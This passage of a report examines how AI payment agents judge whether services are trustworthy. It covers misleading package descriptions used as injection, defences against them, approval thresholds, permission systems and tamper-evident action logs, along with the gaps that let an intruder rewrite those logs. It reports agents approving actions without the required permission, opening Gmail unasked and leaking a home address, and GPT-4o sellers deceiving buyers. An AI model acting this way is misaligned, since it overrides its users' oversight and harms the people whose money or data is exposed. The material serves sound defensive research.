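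Untrusted text can also mislead a model later, when valid evidence is missing. Liao and colleagues found that in 2.4% of comparisons, a model chose correctly with all the evidence, wrongly after they removed one valid piece, and correctly again after they also removed the untrusted statements. An agent can therefore pass a test that includes a reliable supplier record and then fail when that record is unavailable.

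*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype that lets the model run the security checks itself. Four agents in two separate security domains authenticate one another with signed credentials. Following written instructions, a model decides when to carry out each step and may reduce the procedure to one-way authentication if the situation seems to justify it. This makes the system flexible, but a dishonest service could try to persuade the model to weaken the checks, which it couldn't do with ordinary signature-checking code.

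None of these experiments tested whether a model makes better decisions when given a real website certificate or an entry from an agent registry. The signature test comes closest, and its result suggests that the model needs to know both whether a credential is valid and what it proves.

### Defences against misleading descriptions

An obvious remedy is to tell the model who is speaking. Louck and colleagues compared several versions of this with deleting text, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also checked how often each treatment changed the model's choice between honest packages, since a good defence should leave most of those choices unchanged.

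| Treatment | Successful attacks | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as a statement by its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that nobody has checked the claims | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence and tell the model not to base its choice on it | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Delete every description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

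Naming the publisher did not help. The model repeated that the claim came from the rival package, then relied on the claim anyway. Marking the suspect sentence worked much better but sometimes backfired. In one reply, the model mistook the note about the false claim for an official registry warning about the honest package.

The researchers identified suspect sentences with a rule that doesn't require knowing whether a claim is true. Under this rule, a publisher may describe its own package but has no authority to declare a competitor's obsolete. A separate model checks each description for claims about other packages or products on offer, and the software then compares the subject of each claim with the publisher's registered identity. In ordinary descriptions, this method flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%), including some honest comparisons with a competitor.

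When the software deleted a sentence only after this check had flagged the description, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. AttriGuard, a defence that looks for outside text with undue influence on a decision, stopped 7 of the 131 attacks and disturbed 6.9% of the honest choices. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack under its strictest policy, but only because it blocked the agent from installing anything found by searching. It stopped none under two looser policies. Both systems are designed for other kinds of attack, which partly explains these results.

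Deleting suspect sentences has weaknesses too. With the 13 further models, 10.3% of attacks still succeeded. An early version of the tool for locating these sentences followed instructions in the text it was supposed to examine, so a defence that uses a language model can share the weakness it is meant to fix. The rule also lets publishers lie about themselves. A supplier may announce its own new bank details, so the check would not stop an impostor who does this under an identity that the payment agent has already accepted.

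Descriptions can also change after someone has approved them, as in the NSA's WhatsApp example. The agent's software can store a hash of the approved description and ask for approval again if the hash changes. Like the Agent Name Service's monitor, this check would miss a change in behaviour if the description stayed the same.

Another approach is to make lying expensive. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o controlled both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their products, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. With ratings as the only safeguard, the sellers misrepresented their products. They deceived buyers less when the market let them attach a warrant, a deposit that a seller loses if a buyer proves the claim false. The seller's profit on each item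 is

profit = P − C − δE

P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of what the seller actually made, and E is the deposit. δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a good product sells for $100 and costs $60 to make, a poor one costs $20 to make, and the seller forfeits a $90 deposit if a buyer successfully challenges a lie. An honest seller earns $40. A seller who passes off the poor product as the good one earns $80 if no challenge succeeds but loses $10 if one does. Lying therefore earns less than honesty on average once buyers successfully challenge more than 44% of the lies. These prices are invented, but they show that a warrant can work even if many lies go unpunished.

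Challenges are easy to settle in the simulation because the software knows each product's true quality, but real disputes need a judge, as deposits for reviewers do. Lei and colleagues also used only one model, GPT-4o, so a more capable seller might find weaknesses that it missed.

### How many tools are malicious

How strict an agent should be depends partly on how many services are dishonest. DTI cites "reports" that 12% to 20% of the skills in agent repositories are actively malicious. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a particular task. DTI doesn't name the reports, so it's unclear which repositories they covered, when the data was collected, or what counted as malicious.

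Those details could change the meaning. A scanner that flags any skill able to read files would report far more threats than an investigator who counts only skills that steal data. A share of listings also differs from a share of installations. If one person uploads a thousand malicious skills that nobody installs, the repository looks dangerous although users face little extra risk. If a single popular skill turns malicious, the repository could look safe although many users are at risk.

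The true rate of malicious skills also determines how an operator should read a warning. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious skill and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 12% of skills are malicious, about 93% of its warnings are correct, and the agent should refuse anything it flags. If only 0.1% are malicious, about 9% of its warnings are correct, and most of the skills blocked under the same policy would come from honest developers.

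## Rules for deciding whether to proceed

An agent can never be completely certain about a service, so its operator has to decide how much doubt the agent may accept before it stops and asks. That limit depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, an agent can accept much more doubt when buying a $3 picture than when paying a $50,000 invoice.

### The odds an agent needs

Let p be the probability that a service is genuine. If the agent proceeds without asking and the service is genuine, the operator gains G, the time and money that a check would have cost. If the service is fake, the operator loses L. Proceeding is better on average when

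pG > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > L / G

The left side is the odds that the service is genuine. Suppose phoning the supplier about the invoice would cost $20 in staff time and delay. Then L is $50,000 and G is $20, so the payment agent should pay without asking only if the odds are better than 2,500 to 1, a probability of about 99.96%. For a $40 purchase, the odds would only need to be better than 2 to 1.

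Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) derive almost the same threshold for voice assistants in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*. Their proof assumes that asking settles the question, though they note that it sometimes doesn't. If the person who phones would catch only 60% of frauds, the call prevents only 60% of the loss. The threshold then falls to 1,500 to 1 because the check is worth less, not because the payment is safer.

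The formula also treats a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $20. A small company that a $50,000 loss would bankrupt shouldn't treat them as equal. For such cases, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) also requires the probability of a loss above a set size to stay below a fixed limit, even if the average loss is acceptable.

Before asking anyone, an agent can often look for more evidence itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long it should keep looking when people's attention is scarce. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if a question costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six failed searches if it costs 60.

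### Adding up the evidence

Suppose 50 of every 51 invoices like this one are genuine, so the odds that it is genuine start at 50 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the share of genuine suppliers that would show it divided by the share of impostors that would. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for payment agents.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds afterwards |
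|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50 to 1 |
| Valid certificate | 1.05 | 52.5 to 1 |
| Key matches earlier dealings | 1,000 | 52,500 to 1 |

The certificate barely helps because about 95% of impostors have one too. The matching key is far stronger evidence because an impostor would have to steal it. With both, the odds that the service is genuine are well above 2,500 to 1, so the agent can pay.

A key that doesn't match counts against the supplier, but less than one might expect. If genuine suppliers have changed their keys 10% of the time and impostors almost never have the old key, a mismatch multiplies the odds that the invoice is genuine by about 0.1, leaving them at roughly 5 to 1. The agent should stop, even though the invoice is probably still genuine.

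A new service has no earlier key to compare, so the odds stay at 52.5 to 1, which justifies risking up to $1,050 without asking. The starting odds may also be worse for large invoices, because fraudsters prefer them.

### When several checks are really one

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each check adds new evidence. Suppose the payment agent checks that the address matches the contract, that the certificate matches a signed DNS record, and that a registry's log contains a current entry for the agent. Every genuine supplier passes all three checks, and one impostor in 40 passes any given check. Multiplying gives a factor of 40 × 40 × 40, or 64,000, and odds of 3.2 million to 1.

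But all three checks, like the Agent Name Service's, depend on control of the supplier's domain, so an impostor that has taken over the domain can pass them all. If the same impostors pass every time, the three checks together have a factor of only 40, so the true odds are 2,000 to 1 and the agent should have phoned.

More generally, if h is the share of impostors that control whatever the checks have in common, the combined factor cannot exceed 1/h, however many checks the agent adds. To avoid the mistake, whoever sets the factors should ask what share of the impostors that passed every earlier check would also pass the next one. Nearly all of them would pass the DNS record check. Fewer would pass a check against bank details that the company has held for years, because taking over a domain doesn't change those details. If the details match, and only one in 100 of the remaining impostors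 could produce a match, the odds rise from 2,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1.

Second opinions from language models have the same problem. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made the same mistakes on true-or-false questions. They estimated how many independent forecasters N agents are worth with the formula

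N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. It was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be worth no more than 1.43. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2.

Those were small models, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to invoices. But better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. An operator who wants to check an invoice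 will probably learn more by comparing it with the bank details on file than by asking another model.

### Leaving the decision to the model

The language model can read the whole invoice and notice something odd that nobody wrote a rule for. It also costs little and doesn't interrupt anyone. Some products already rely on the model's judgment. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Even with the setting "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely.

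The threshold formula shows why this is risky for large payments. A 99.9% chance that the supplier is genuine is too low for the invoice and a 99.99% chance is high enough, so the model would have to tell the two apart. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, agents typically stated a confidence of 90% to 100%, but a single agent was right only about 70% of the time.

Models are also worse at holding back than at acting. Latif and colleagues cite AgentAbstain, a test pairing each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. This fits the experiments with scam websites, where agents often named a risk and went ahead anyway.

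### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary code can enforce a rule no matter how persuasive an invoice is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule that requires the agent to consult a person when its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. A $50,000 bank transfer would exceed the budget, if not also meet the other conditions, regardless of the model's assessment of the supplier.

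*Agent Trust Infrastructure* tested rules of this kind in a simulated group of organisations, using five older or smaller models. The rules raised the share of attempts stopped from 40% to 80% across the 11 types of attack measured in every configuration. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks added less than a thousandth of a second per request. Without the rules, results depended heavily on the model. Two models never resisted instructions hidden in data, while another resisted 93% of the time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* acknowledges that the rules did little about hidden instructions. A rule against repeating a transaction stopped only 75% of attempts, because it looked for a transaction number that some models left out.

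The most common rule is a list of approved tools or websites. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, lets its operator allow or deny particular tools, commands, domains and tool servers. Such a list is effective, but it excludes honest services that aren't on it. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which would exclude a small specialist travel service that the user wants to book with.

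Signed payment mandates are more flexible. In version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from April 2026, they work as follows:

1. The user signs an open mandate that sets limits on what the agent may buy and spend.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the order.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate containing a hash of that order.
4. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credential each check that the closed mandate stays within the open one. The closed mandate works only once.

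This prevents anyone from changing the order after the agent signs it, but a dishonest seller can still mislead the agent into signing for the wrong thing. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight high-risk. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment was available.

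The limits protect the user only if the payment system checks them. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. A blockchain checks only the fields that the buyer's wallet signed, according to *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The paper sampled 26,653 digital-dollar payments, nearly all of them from agent payment services where the sender could be identified. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted the payment. The money would still have gone to the named merchant, but usually nothing on the blockchain tied the payment to a particular order, so the merchant could have counted it towards someone else's order at the same price.

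A spending limit can also fail to stop an unauthorized purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, after which its agent finds a cheaper seller. Buying from that seller would be within budget, but the agent has no authority to do it. For the invoice, a mandate that names the supplier's bank account would be much safer than one that allows up to $50,000 for "supplies".

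### Relying on a registry or score

A registry can examine a service once on behalf of thousands of agents, including those whose small operators could not afford to examine it themselves. If the service turns out to be dishonest, one update can warn all the agents. An honest new service also has to prove itself only once.

The operator then has to trust the registry, and there are already many to choose from. DTI, which runs its own registry, lists efforts led by Google, the Linux Foundation and a nonprofit called Aria.bar, along with others that let agents certify themselves.

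A registry entry is best treated as one more piece of evidence with its own factor. An entry that confirms only control of a domain should get a factor close to 1 against look-alike domains, since an impostor can get one too. An entry from a registry that has checked company records and bank details might get 100. A score based on anonymous ratings should get very little weight because fraudsters can easily produce them. The entry doesn't account for L, so the operator still has to set the threshold. Relying on the same entry may be reasonable for a $40 purchase but not for a $50,000 one.

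### Asking a person

A person can phone the supplier on a known number and take responsibility for the decision. Companies already use such checks for payments made by people. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers also want to approve the final purchase themselves.

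People who approve many requests stop reading them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

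| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Writing rules made people less safe. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate may be high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, but the group also blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall. No real money was involved, so people might be more careful with a real invoice. Still, even those who reviewed every action approved about 40% of the ones they had not requested.

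Real incidents show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests under time pressure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action sometimes looks harmless when the danger lies in what came before it. For example, a user asked to approve "Pay invoice 4417" can't tell from the request that the bank details changed yesterday.

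Commercial agents tend towards either always asking for approval or never asking. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it asked for approval every time an action needed permission. They found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

A sensible compromise is to have code decide which payments need approval, while the model can add approval requests but never remove them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that company policy, not the model, should define what counts as high-impact. It also recommends that each request name the action and its key details. For the invoice, the request should show the payee, the amount, the old and new bank details, and a phone number from the company's own records, because the impostor may answer a number taken from the invoice.

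### Reducing the possible loss

The operator can also lower L, which lowers the odds the agent needs. At 52.5 to 1, the agent can't justify a $50,000 payment, but it can justify a first order of $500 because the expected loss is about $9, less than the $20 cost of a phone call.

The limit has to apply to the total. If the agent split the $50,000 into 100 payments of $500, each would look acceptable, but together they would carry an expected loss of about $935. All copies of an agent should also share one limit per payee. Otherwise, a fraudster could collect $500 from each of a thousand copies.

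A small first payment helps most if it produces new evidence. Before paying more, the company can wait for the goods to arrive or ask the supplier, through a known contact, whether it received the money. A fraudster may deliver the first order to win a larger one, so the company should raise its payment limit gradually.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the buyer receives the goods. Coinbase offers this for digital dollars through its Commerce Payments Protocol, in which only a named operator can release the money. It accounted for 0.5% of the payments sampled in *Signed but Unbound*. Escrow reduces losses from sellers that never deliver, but someone has to decide disputes. It does little when a supplier bills for goods it claims to have delivered last month.

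A single-use credential limits what a thief can do with stolen payment details. The issuer can create a card token that works for one merchant, up to one amount, until a certain date. The payment will still go to the wrong merchant if the agent requested the token for that merchant. Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokens linked to customers' own cards, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October.

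Isolating software has a similar effect to setting a spending limit. An agent can run an unfamiliar tool in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the company's files or passwords. DTI objects that many useful tasks require personal data and the open internet. For those tasks, the operator can still grant narrow permissions, such as read-only access to one calendar, and withdraw them when the task is done. But Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a folder permission within a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent.

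A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but none of these measures can undo a leak of personal data. In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Meta's agent Muse had given out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to the house. A spending limit would not have prevented this. The potential loss also has no clear upper limit, because the recipient can copy the data and misuse it years later. For sensitive data, the agent should send only what the task requires, and the operator should set L by the kind of data, not the price of the purchase. A $15 booking that requires a passport number may need more checking than a $500 order for paper.

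### Who should choose the roots of trust

All of these rules depend on a list of certificate authorities, registries or companies that the agent accepts without proof. Someone has to choose that list, and the choice affects which services can do business with the agent.

Users know their own needs and suffer if the choice is wrong, but most have no basis for judging a certificate authority. The participants in Yan's experiment mostly postponed even simple decisions. In practice, users will accept whatever list of authorities comes with the product.

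The operator of a company's payment agent is in a better position because it already has contracts, bank details and a reason to avoid losses. Companies can also recognise each other directly, without a common root. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a design in which each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges keys with partners it chooses. Each authority can vouch only for its own organisation's agents, which limits the damage if someone breaks into it. But 1,000 companies would need 499,500 exchanges to all deal with one another, and a supplier that nobody has met would start with no partners.

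Model developers have more expertise than most operators and can update millions of agents quickly, much as Firefox blocked eMudhra's keys within three hours. But they could favour their own payment services or business partners, and an operator that has built its purchasing around one developer's list may find it expensive to leave. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what the software may do. Developer toolkits can also shift control over which roots agents trust. Courtney and colleagues plan for the Agent Name Service's toolkit to download the root certificates of every approved registration authority, so whoever approved those authorities would in effect choose the roots for every agent built with the toolkit.

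A government can check identities against company registers and punish fraud, which private registries can't do. Estonia already lets agents get official digital identities, according to DTI. But a government could also exclude its critics or foreign competitors. An agent that trades across borders would need to accept the roots of many states, some of which would run them badly.

A mistake in a shared list can also affect every agent that uses it. Suppose a million agents can each lose $1,000, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting a bad root in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 agents accept a bad root that year and lose around $100,000 in total. If all the agents use the same list, the average loss is the same, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion at once. An insurer could easily cover the first kind of loss but might refuse the second.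 But a professionally maintained list should fail less often than a million amateur ones, so the average loss could be much lower.

Honest newcomers face a similar problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that trying elsewhere after a rejection gives much less protection when everyone makes the same errors. If five buyers each wrongly reject 10% of honest newcomers independently, all five will reject only one in 100,000, but if they use the same list, all five will reject one in ten.

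For business payments, the best arrangement is probably a professionally maintained default list of trusted roots that operators can shorten or extend. The maintainer should be able to block a compromised root immediately for everyone, since waiting for each operator would leave many agents exposed. Adding a root is less urgent and can wait for the operator's approval. The agent should never be able to add one, because a dishonest service could then get its certificate authority onto the list just by persuading the model that it was trustworthy.

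## How an agent's actions can be recorded in a log that resists tampering

Some payments will go wrong whatever rules an operator sets, and someone then has to establish what the agent did. Suppose the payment agent has sent the $50,000 to an impostor. The company's insurer may ask which bank details the agent saw, which rule let the payment through and who approved it. An ordinary log can record all of this, but whoever administers the logging server can edit it, perhaps to hide their own mistake. Several groups have therefore designed agent logs in which later changes leave evidence. Like Certificate Transparency, these logs use hashes, signatures and Merkle trees, but each entry describes an action instead of a certificate.

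### One payment, from proposal to audit

The details differ, but most of the designs could handle the invoice by having a gateway, which is ordinary software between the model and the bank, record the agent's actions.

1. The model proposes the payment. The gateway checks it against the company's rules, which require a manager's approval for this amount.
2. The manager approves. The gateway writes a first entry, which includes a hash of the exact request it is about to send to the bank.
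3. The gateway signs the entry and submits it to a log, preferably one that another organisation runs.
4. The log's software adds the entry to its tree and returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the log's signature.
5. The gateway sends the request to the bank.
6. The bank answers. The gateway signs and submits a second entry, with a hash of the answer and a reference to the first entry.

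The gateway holds the signing key because text on an invoice could cause a model to sign something false. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft for an IETF logging standard, separates the two main roles, with the agent's operator signing the entries and an independent "evidence custodian" running the log.

The log needs only a hash of each record, so the company can keep the bank details to itself and show the full record to an auditor later. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for that record:

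| Field | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment the model proposed |
| Policy | The rules that ran, their version and their verdicts |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the exact request they saw |
| Execution | The instruction as the gateway sent it to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's answer or error message |
| Context | Hashes of the invoice and anything else the model read |
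| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | Who asked the agent to pay, and with what authority |

They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers, it may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This loses some useful evidence. In the experiments with scam websites, for instance, the agents' own words showed that they had noticed a risk before paying.

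The gateway writes an entry before the payment because a crash or break-in at the wrong moment could otherwise leave the payment with no record. It writes a second entry afterwards so that the log shows whether the money moved. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) covers the first entry, tying the decision to allow or deny an action to the exact request. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) covers what happens next and gives each action one of five states: planned, dispatched, confirmed, failed or reverted. The gateway may record "confirmed" only with a hash of the answer it received. If the bank later reverses the payment, the reversal gets its own entry and the original stays unchanged.

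Mih's draft also requires an entry for every action that the rules blocked. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the approval rule ever stopped a payment.

Waiting for a receipt before paying means that payments stop whenever the log is unreachable. This is probably acceptable for a $50,000 transfer. For routine steps such as reading a web page, the gateway can continue without waiting and submit its entries in batches.

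An auditor who investigates the payment months later would make five checks:

1. Hash the full record and compare the result with the logged entry.
2. Verify the gateway's signature.
3. Verify the inclusion proof and the log's signature.
4. Confirm that both entries refer to the same request and that the approval came first.
5. Compare the log with the bank's own statement.

The first four checks show that nobody has changed the records since the gateway logged them, but only the fifth can reveal a payment that the gateway never logged. If the company has lost the full record, the hash proves that a record existed but not what it contained.

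### Three systems and what they measured

Zhang developed PunkGo (February 2026) for people who run agents on their own computers. Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their machines. PunkGo's central program, which Zhang calls a kernel, checks whether an agent may act on a given file or service and subtracts an amount for the action from a budget. It then adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's identifier, position and hash. The user can require approval for some kinds of action. If the user refuses, the agent still loses 20% of the amount for that action, which discourages it from flooding the user with requests.

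Recording took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for a read-only action and about 1.3 for one that made a change. The kernel handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent needs. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the software loaded every stored hash first. That loading step made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

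In one attack test, Zhang edited an entry directly in the database, and the entry's inclusion proof then failed against the original root. But an intruder with administrator rights could alter the database and rebuild the whole tree, and the edit would then be detectable only if someone elsewhere had saved the old root. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose but doesn't yet publish them. It also doesn't log forbidden actions, which is the opposite of Mih's rule. In another test, it refused all five forbidden actions without making an entry.

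Agent Flight Recorder, from September 2026, is for disputes between organisations. It combines a Merkle tree with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. Nothing comes after the last entry, however, so a chain alone doesn't protect it. The recorder therefore also groups entries into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each one and links the batches with

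R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1))

M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t) is the 32-byte value that the recorder publishes on a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches.

An intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite whatever the recorder hasn't published yet, so smaller batches are safer, but they cost more. The next table assumes one action a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected the costs from 100 test transactions and assumed fees.

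| Actions per batch | Unprotected period | Cost per 100,000 actions on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Completing a batch of 100 took about 30 milliseconds. The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten places. By itself, the hash chain exposed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, and the Merkle trees exposed the rest. Only the blockchain exposed split views.

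The fixed fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the one relevant rule check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only anchor strangers can use without first agreeing on a trusted party. This holds for publishing the hashes, but the insurer still has to learn which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. The company announces this itself, for example in a signed document, so the insurer again needs a reason to believe that a key belongs to the company.

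Agent Trust Infrastructure, from November 2026, has the simplest log of the three. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time and the tool, along with a hash of the tool's arguments, such as the payee and amount. The organisation signs each entry with the key of its own certificate authority and links it to the previous one. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds. The software caught forged signatures and changes to any of these fields, but it missed the deletion of entries from the end because nothing recorded how many entries the log should have. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* acknowledges that anyone with the signing key could also write an entirely new log that passes every check.

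The log still had a use besides detecting tampering. When a single request read private data from two offices, the software allowed it because legitimate work can look the same, but flagged it for review.

| | PunkGo | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an auditor has to trust | The kernel, the hardware and the machine's administrator | The recorder until any break-in, and the blockchain | The organisation's software and signing key |
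| Typical time to record an action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Tampering that tests exposed | Edits, if the old root survives | Edits, deletions, reordering and split views | Edits and forged signatures |
| Main gap | An administrator can rebuild the log | An action can bypass the recorder | A key holder can rewrite the log |

The times aren't directly comparable, since PunkGo's include permission checks and saving to disk. All three are negligible next to a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds. The designers also ran all the attack tests themselves. Those tests mostly confirm that the code applies well-understood mathematics correctly, but they don't show how well the systems would resist an intruder looking for a way around them.

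An outside copy of the latest root or checkpoint would address some of the gaps in the last row of the table, because it would expose a rebuilt or shortened log. Independent witnesses could provide this copy without a blockchain. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering an agent's chained records with an outside service for this reason. An outside copy would not reveal an action that never reached the recorder, so that gap needs a different remedy.

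### SCITT, a common format for signed statements

If every company invents its own log, an insurer needs different software for each. The IETF's answer is SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It standardises how organisations sign, log and check statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define three main parts:

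- A signed statement is a claim with its issuer's signature, such as "this program passed a security scan on 3 May".
- A transparency service checks the signature and its own admission rules, then adds the statement to an append-only log.
- A receipt is the service's signed proof that the statement is in the log.

Certificate Transparency fits this pattern, with certificate authorities as the issuers and certificates as the statements. SCITT was designed with software supply chains in mind, but the service can log a statement without interpreting it, so the statement could also be "our agent paid invoice 4417". An issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. The service must also log its own admission rules, so an auditor can later check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. GoDaddy's code for the Agent Name Service issues similar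 receipts, but for agents' registrations.

The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's page tracking the working group's documents, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed that a companion document on how programs communicate with a transparency service was being edited for publication. The IETF's steering group is due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had just begun another.

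None of these four documents defines a record for AI agents. The page also lists 39 related drafts, most of them individual proposals. More than a dozen cover how to record what agents do, including those by Emirdag, Mih, Munoz and Toraman, and these overlap a good deal. One draft about agents' payments was discontinued in August. An operator can use the standard for signing and receipts today, but the fields in a record are not yet settled, so two companies that both use SCITT may be unable to interpret each other's records automatically.

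### Logging the software instead of the actions

Some systems log the software a machine runs but not the actions it takes, which requires far fewer entries. If a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day but gets new software once a week, the company would make one entry a week instead of 70,000 and would reveal nothing about its payments.

The Go checksum database, a log run by Google, holds a hash for each version of each public Go package. When a developer's computer downloads a version for the first time, it compares the download's hash with the one in the log. An attacker who later changes the code under the same version number can't give the new code to one victim while everyone else gets the original. Sigstore, an open-source project, records software signatures in a log. A developer logs in with an existing account, gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and signs the release.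 The log entry shows that the signature was made during those ten minutes, so the developer doesn't have to guard a key for years.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, also checks the software running on each server. Apple publishes a hash of every software build for these servers in a log and lets researchers inspect the builds. Hardware in each server signs a statement about the build the server has started, and the phone encrypts the user's request so that only servers running a logged build can read it.

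This works well for software whose important properties follow from its code. If the code has no function for saving a user's request, researchers can confirm this once, and it holds for every request. An agent's code and model reveal much less about how it will behave, because its behaviour also depends on what it reads. The same model with the same instructions may pay one invoice and refuse another because of a single sentence. The software tested in *Agent Trust Infrastructure* verified that each agent was running the approved model, tools and instructions, and stopped every attempt to replace them. But agents resisted instructions hidden in their input data in only 52% of trials, compared with 51% without these checks.

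If the payment agent sends $50,000 to an impostor, a software log could thus show that the model wasn't swapped, but it couldn't explain the payment. The investigator would also need the invoice the model read. Even then, rerunning the model on the same invoice may give a different answer, because models usually generate text partly at random.

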